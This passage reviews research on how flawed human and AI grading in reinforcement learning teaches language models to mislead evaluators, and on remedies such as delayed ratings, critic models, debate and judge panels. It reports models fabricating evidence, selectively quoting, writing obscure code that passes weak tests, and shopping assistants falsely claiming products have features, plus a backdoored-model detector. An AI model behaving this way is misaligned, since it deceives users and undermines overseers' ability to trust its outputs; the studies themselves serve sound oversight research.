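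The researchers could measure true accuracy in both tasks. For the reading questions, three to five people without a time limit had already established the correct answer. For the programs, the researchers used an average of 34 automatic tests per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a general grader fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the other using a grader fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments from the same kind of reading task. For programming, they lacked enough human judgments to fit a grader, so they simulated a rater. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher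 than that between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

The main evaluation used only human judges, of whom 35 were experienced readers and 10 were students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether a model had written each answer before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that they accepted.

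| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general grader | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific grader | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' accuracy barely improved. After training with the task-specific grader, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed cannot explain the rise.

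Evaluators also kept trying. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

A developer who spot-checked 100 reading answers, half of them wrong, and judged them as these evaluators did in the task-specific setting would reject about 30 of the 50 wrong answers before training and about 17 afterwards. Errors would seem to have fallen by about two fifths, although half the answers would still be wrong. An answer key would expose the problem at once, which is how Wen and colleagues found it, but no such key exists for much of what people ask a chatbot.

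The result also affects the earlier break-even calculation, which treated the detection rate as fixed. If rejecting a wrong answer is a rough measure of detection, training with the task-specific grader cut the rate from 59% to 35%. At 59%, a wrong answer loses to a correct one even if all the remaining raters prefer it, but at 35% it wins if more than 77% of them do. Developers collect fresh labels on a trained model's answers to keep the grader up to date, and these labels could therefore be less reliable than the original ones.

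### What made wrong answers convincing

Before training, the reading model often made its mistakes easy to spot by switching from one answer to the other mid-argument or citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers stayed consistent, and their faulty reasoning was harder to spot. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more believable, especially when they included statistics. Some arguments selectively quoted real sentences from the passage, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

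The trained programming model's programs were more tangled than the starting model's and had fewer separate, named parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

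The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement, but it removed a clue that had led evaluators to reject bad programs. In this task, training got rid of obvious flaws faster than it made programs correct.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, with a classifier applied to a model's internal activity. This kind of classifier scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on the model trained with the two simplest tests. A detector that works on planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors caused by an ordinary flaw in the reward.

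### More time without the text

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because training had not rewarded the model for arguing well. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, are largely responsible for making errors this persuasive.

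Haste among the original raters cannot explain the whole effect. The raters for the task-specific grader were told to do their best and had no time limit. Yet training against that grader raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points for the grader built on Chatbot Arena's casual votes.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique based on the experiment's code. They found that both reading graders received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The graders could reward an argument for sounding convincing, but could not check it against the text. According to Wen, the people who had judged without a time limit had not seen the whole passage either. If so, like the evaluators of the simulated robot hand, they could not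 have made up for the missing information by taking longer.

The policy also received only the first few hundred words of the text, leaving out most of it. Chandna and colleagues estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in almost 90% of cases, so the policy could hardly raise its score by being right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

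Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general grader, giving both the grader and the policy the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the grader's score rose.

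Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for doing so.

The new runs covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, so they do not show whether the more accurate model's remaining errors were more convincing. But even if the false positive rate had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, wrong answers that people accept would have fallen from 24% of all answers to 20%, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

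The original experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to fool people when its grader cannot check the facts. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does this, because a developer would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. Real blind spots fall between these two cases, because a grader's general knowledge may cover a drug interaction that its raters missed, but not the plot of a story it was never given.

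The models were also small and dated from around 2023. The evaluators gave right-or-wrong verdicts on only two kinds of task, and the programming reward used no human labels.

### Chatbots that had the facts

Later experiments avoided one of these problems by giving the policy the information it needed to be truthful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could read a table of three products' features, while the customer saw at most the prices. A larger language model played the customer and compared the assistants' service as soon as each conversation ended. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

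Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the real benefit fell until its average was below zero, meaning the typical customer would have done better to buy nothing. One trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had that resolution, when neither did.

In a follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such an assistant made false claims about the cheapest product, where it had most to gain from pleasing the customer. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant said it had the feature 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. The odds rose about 16-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second, somewhat more than the 14-fold rise in the worked example with k = 5.

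The researchers used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the assistant took to be true about the products, and these estimates changed much less than its claims did. The assistant still had the information, but the information had less influence on what it told customers.

These studies are limited because they used small models and had a language model stand in for the raters during training. The customers also could not check a feature before rating, so they could not catch any of the false claims. A shopper who could read the label on the box would have caught some of them.

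*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied the extreme case, in which the reward depends only on how far a model changes someone's beliefs. Training on that reward substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Some fabrications were deceptive and others were hallucinations. But the models became both better behaved and more persuasive when the researchers combined guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that accounted for alignment.

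In the shopping experiments, changing when customers gave their ratings was enough to reverse the trend. Liang and colleagues let the simulated customers learn whether the purchase met their requirement before rating the service, and satisfaction and real benefit then rose together. The customers had no more expertise than before, but they knew whether the television had the resolution they had asked for.

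## Slower labels, assisted raters and AI judges

Developers can change the source of judgment by delaying ratings until customers know what they have bought. They can also collect fewer, more careful ratings, give raters an AI assistant, or use AI judges.

A change shrinks a blind spot, given by the earlier formula (1 − d) × q, if it raises the detection rate, d, or lowers q, the share of unaware raters who prefer the flawed answer. If the new judges catch the old flaws but miss others, the blind spot has only moved, and training will favour the flaws they miss.

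### Fewer and more careful judgments

Suppose a developer can afford either nine quick ratings or one from a pharmacist. If 10% of quick raters notice a drug error and 70% of the others prefer the flawed answer, a majority of the nine will favour the flawed answer 79% of the time. A pharmacist who notices the error 90% of the time, and is as likely as the quick raters to prefer the flawed answer after missing it, will pick that answer 7% of the time.

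Graders need thousands of labels, though, and pharmacists are expensive. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to get more use out of each expert judgment. An expert scores a sample of the policy's outputs and writes a detailed assessment of each. The researchers train a grader to reproduce these assessments, then train the policy against the grader for a few hundred steps. The expert then assesses new outputs from the changed policy, and the researchers update the grader before training the policy further.

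The researchers used two tasks that no program can check. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. As a benchmark, the researchers had the expert score every output during training, which took up to roughly 100,000 assessments. The refreshed graders produced the same improvement with a third of the expert assessments for the stories and a tenth for the research plans. With a twentieth of the assessments, Qwen3-8B made about 80% of the improvement on the stories.

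Much of the benefit came from the written reasons. When the researchers trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, the policy started to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, and the expert's opinion of the stories fell. Ordinary preference data also lack reasons. However, human reasons might help less, because Wu's participants often justified choices they had not made.

The experiment used Claude Opus models in place of a human expert and measured success by the same models' scores. It shows that a grader can learn an expert's standards from fewer judgments, but any consistent mistake by the expert would count as part of those standards. The method also still takes a lot of expert time. The less demanding of the two successful runs on research plans began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At 50 minutes each, the first batch alone would take a person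 2,500 hours.

Careful work can realistically take 50 minutes per item, but that much time does not guarantee a good label. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced programmers to review code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than two OpenAI models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the reviewers' short comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. In the study of emissions tables, too, the kind of error mattered much more than the time people took. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, untimed judgments did not protect the reading grader, which never saw the passage.

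### Raters with an AI critic

The models that beat the programmers were critics, which quote parts of an answer and describe what is wrong with them. A developer can show these comments to a rater instead of replacing the rater with a critic.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had included on purpose. People spotted these flaws 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

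An increase of that size could change which answer a grader learns to score higher. If 70% of the people who miss a flaw prefer the flawed answer, the grader scores that answer 0.04 points higher than the correct one when 27% of people detect the flaw, and 0.47 points lower when 45% do. But these participants were looking for flaws, so ordinary raters would probably start from a lower detection rate.

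An assistant may also fail to report a flaw it has detected. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at predicting whether an answer had a flaw than at writing a critique that identified it. The gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a critic model on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic found a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When second raters rated answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The critic had picked out the answers in the first group, so the comparison overstates how much critiques would help with a typical answer. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms, since the critics invented bugs more often than people did.

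People who wrote reviews with the critic's help often deleted its comments. They caught about as many problems as the critic did alone and invented fewer. But the false criticisms they let through could harm a grader more than ordinary mistakes do. Different raters' mistakes partly cancel out, but a critic may raise the same false objection with every rater who sees a certain kind of answer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that consistent new biases might make training worse, but they did not test this by training a chatbot on assisted labels.

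### When raters adopt the AI's mistakes

A recent test suggests that some forms of assistance change raters' blind spots. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In another, they worked through a list of subtasks, many of which Gemini had already filled in.

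The table shows people's accuracy without help and with it, depending on whether the same AI model got the question right by itself.

| Help | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Claude Sonnet | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks partly filled in by Gemini | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

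Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help corrected only about a fifth of the AI's errors, compared with more than a third without it. Training a grader on the assisted labels would therefore give it fewer of the corrections that people are there to provide. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

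When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from its list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, even though the order was random and they could not see Sonnet's ranking.

These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The assistants also had no search engine, while the AI that produced the comparison answers had one on two factual datasets. Assistants with a search engine might have done less harm.

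The form of the help also matters. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. People checking sentences from Gemini's answers relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. On sentences where the AI was least confident, showing only search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. For the painkiller question, that would mean showing raters the official warning about ACE inhibitors and leaving the verdict to them. In the study, however, the benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful.

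### Debate before a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested assisted judging with language models in every role. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the defence.

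Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. Reducing false positives is more useful for training, because a judge that accepts wrong solutions rewards the policy for producing them.

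Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the models' later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit at lower cost from one independent critique.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings. In one of them, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was added. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, much as people may have done with Sonnet's candidate answers.

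Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A program could check the solutions to all the problems, which let the researchers measure the judges' errors, but the results don't show how debate would work on medical advice. Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels and did not train a policy on them.

### Judging after the consequences

Sometimes a flaw is easier to expose by waiting for the outcome than through a critic's argument. For the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to test two of the assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome. Each participant asked about some products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

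| Participants' results | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, although one assistant left customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Once buyers knew the outcome, the difference was obvious even without expertise.

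Developers do not have to wait for real outcomes during training, because a language model can simulate them. If the simulation does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant cannot raise its rating by creating false hopes, even if the simulation contains mistakes.

Those mistakes can still hide a flaw. A television's resolution is easy to reveal, but kidney damage may take weeks to appear and can have many causes. A simulator without information about the drug interaction would predict that the patient would be fine, missing the same harm as the rater. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

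### Working out what the rater believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose leaving the rater's judgment as it is and changing how developers interpret it. A rater who approves when the robot hand is in front of the ball believes the hand has grasped it. If developers know this, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

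In their model, a rating adds up an answer's features:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × value the rater places on it)

The answer's true worth is calculated from the same values, but with the actual strength of each feature. Suppose a rater values warmth at 2 points and safety at 3. The ibuprofen answer is warm and seems safe, so the rater gives it 5 points and gives a plain paracetamol answer 3. A developer who knew what the rater believed about each answer could work out both values from these ratings. The ibuprofen answer is not safe for this patient, so its corrected score is 2, below the paracetamol answer's 3.

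The ratings do not always contain enough information for this. If every answer had seemed both warm and safe, the developer would have learned only that the two features together were worth 5 points. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across everything the rater sees, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

The correction also requires a model of the rater's beliefs and a system that can tell that ibuprofen is unsafe here. Lang and Forré think modeling those beliefs exactly is unrealistic, and suggest building an approximate model from a large AI model's internal representations. Their work is theoretical, so it does not show how well this would perform.

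### AI judges and written criteria

An AI judge can read every output without tiring and run checks that a hurried rater would skip. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker searched for evidence on each claim, and the researchers used the most common of up to 50 verdicts. This method judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. An AI judge with a drug database could look up interactions for every answer about painkillers, which is more than a team of pharmacists could do.

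AI judges have weaknesses too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, for example, they favored flattering answers more than people did. Developers therefore often give them a rubric.

Some AI graders write their own criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one at the AI company DeepSeek, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It writes criteria suited to the question, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Its judgments improved when the researchers ran it several times and added up each answer's scores.

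Useful criteria are hard to produce, though. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without criteria and 75.9% with criteria it had written itself. Its score rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts. Developers can filter criteria this way only if they know the correct verdicts, and in a blind spot they don't.

Criteria that sound harmless can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 generally desirable values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

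The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an AI judge that used one of these rubrics. They did this for each of the 20 values, and again with 20 rubrics that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately with users 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

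These effects are small, and the researchers had searched through 3,602 values for ones likely to cause them. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but weak evidence about how often this happens in practice.

The judge was following its instructions, so a more attentive judge would not have solved this problem. The rubric made agreement more attractive, which corresponds to raising q in the formula. The fix is to reword the rubric, for example to say that a supportive answer should still correct a dangerous mistake.

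### How much a panel of AI judges adds

A developer could also ask several AI judges and go with the majority. That helps most when the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using comparisons from RewardBench 2. Among leading models from different companies, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Among three Gemini models it was 0.40, so using judges from several companies did not make their errors more independent.

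If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.206 with one another, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each of the three was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

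*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, whose nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

The formula describes how much evidence a panel provides but does not predict its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also tried a panel of 11 that combined leading models with weaker open ones. It was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, scoring 71.3% to the smaller panel's 68.0%.

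### Dividing the work between people and AI

People can add evidence that another AI judge would not. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. Unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

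In practice, it was hard to know which source to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, answer sources and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best decision rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than when they used the better source throughout.

Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, where the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. They kept its verdict when more than 62% of its samples agreed, and sent the remaining 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% with unassisted people, and to 91.3% when people could see the AI's evidence.

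This arrangement sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure, so they never see its confident mistakes. To find those, a developer would also have to send people a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.
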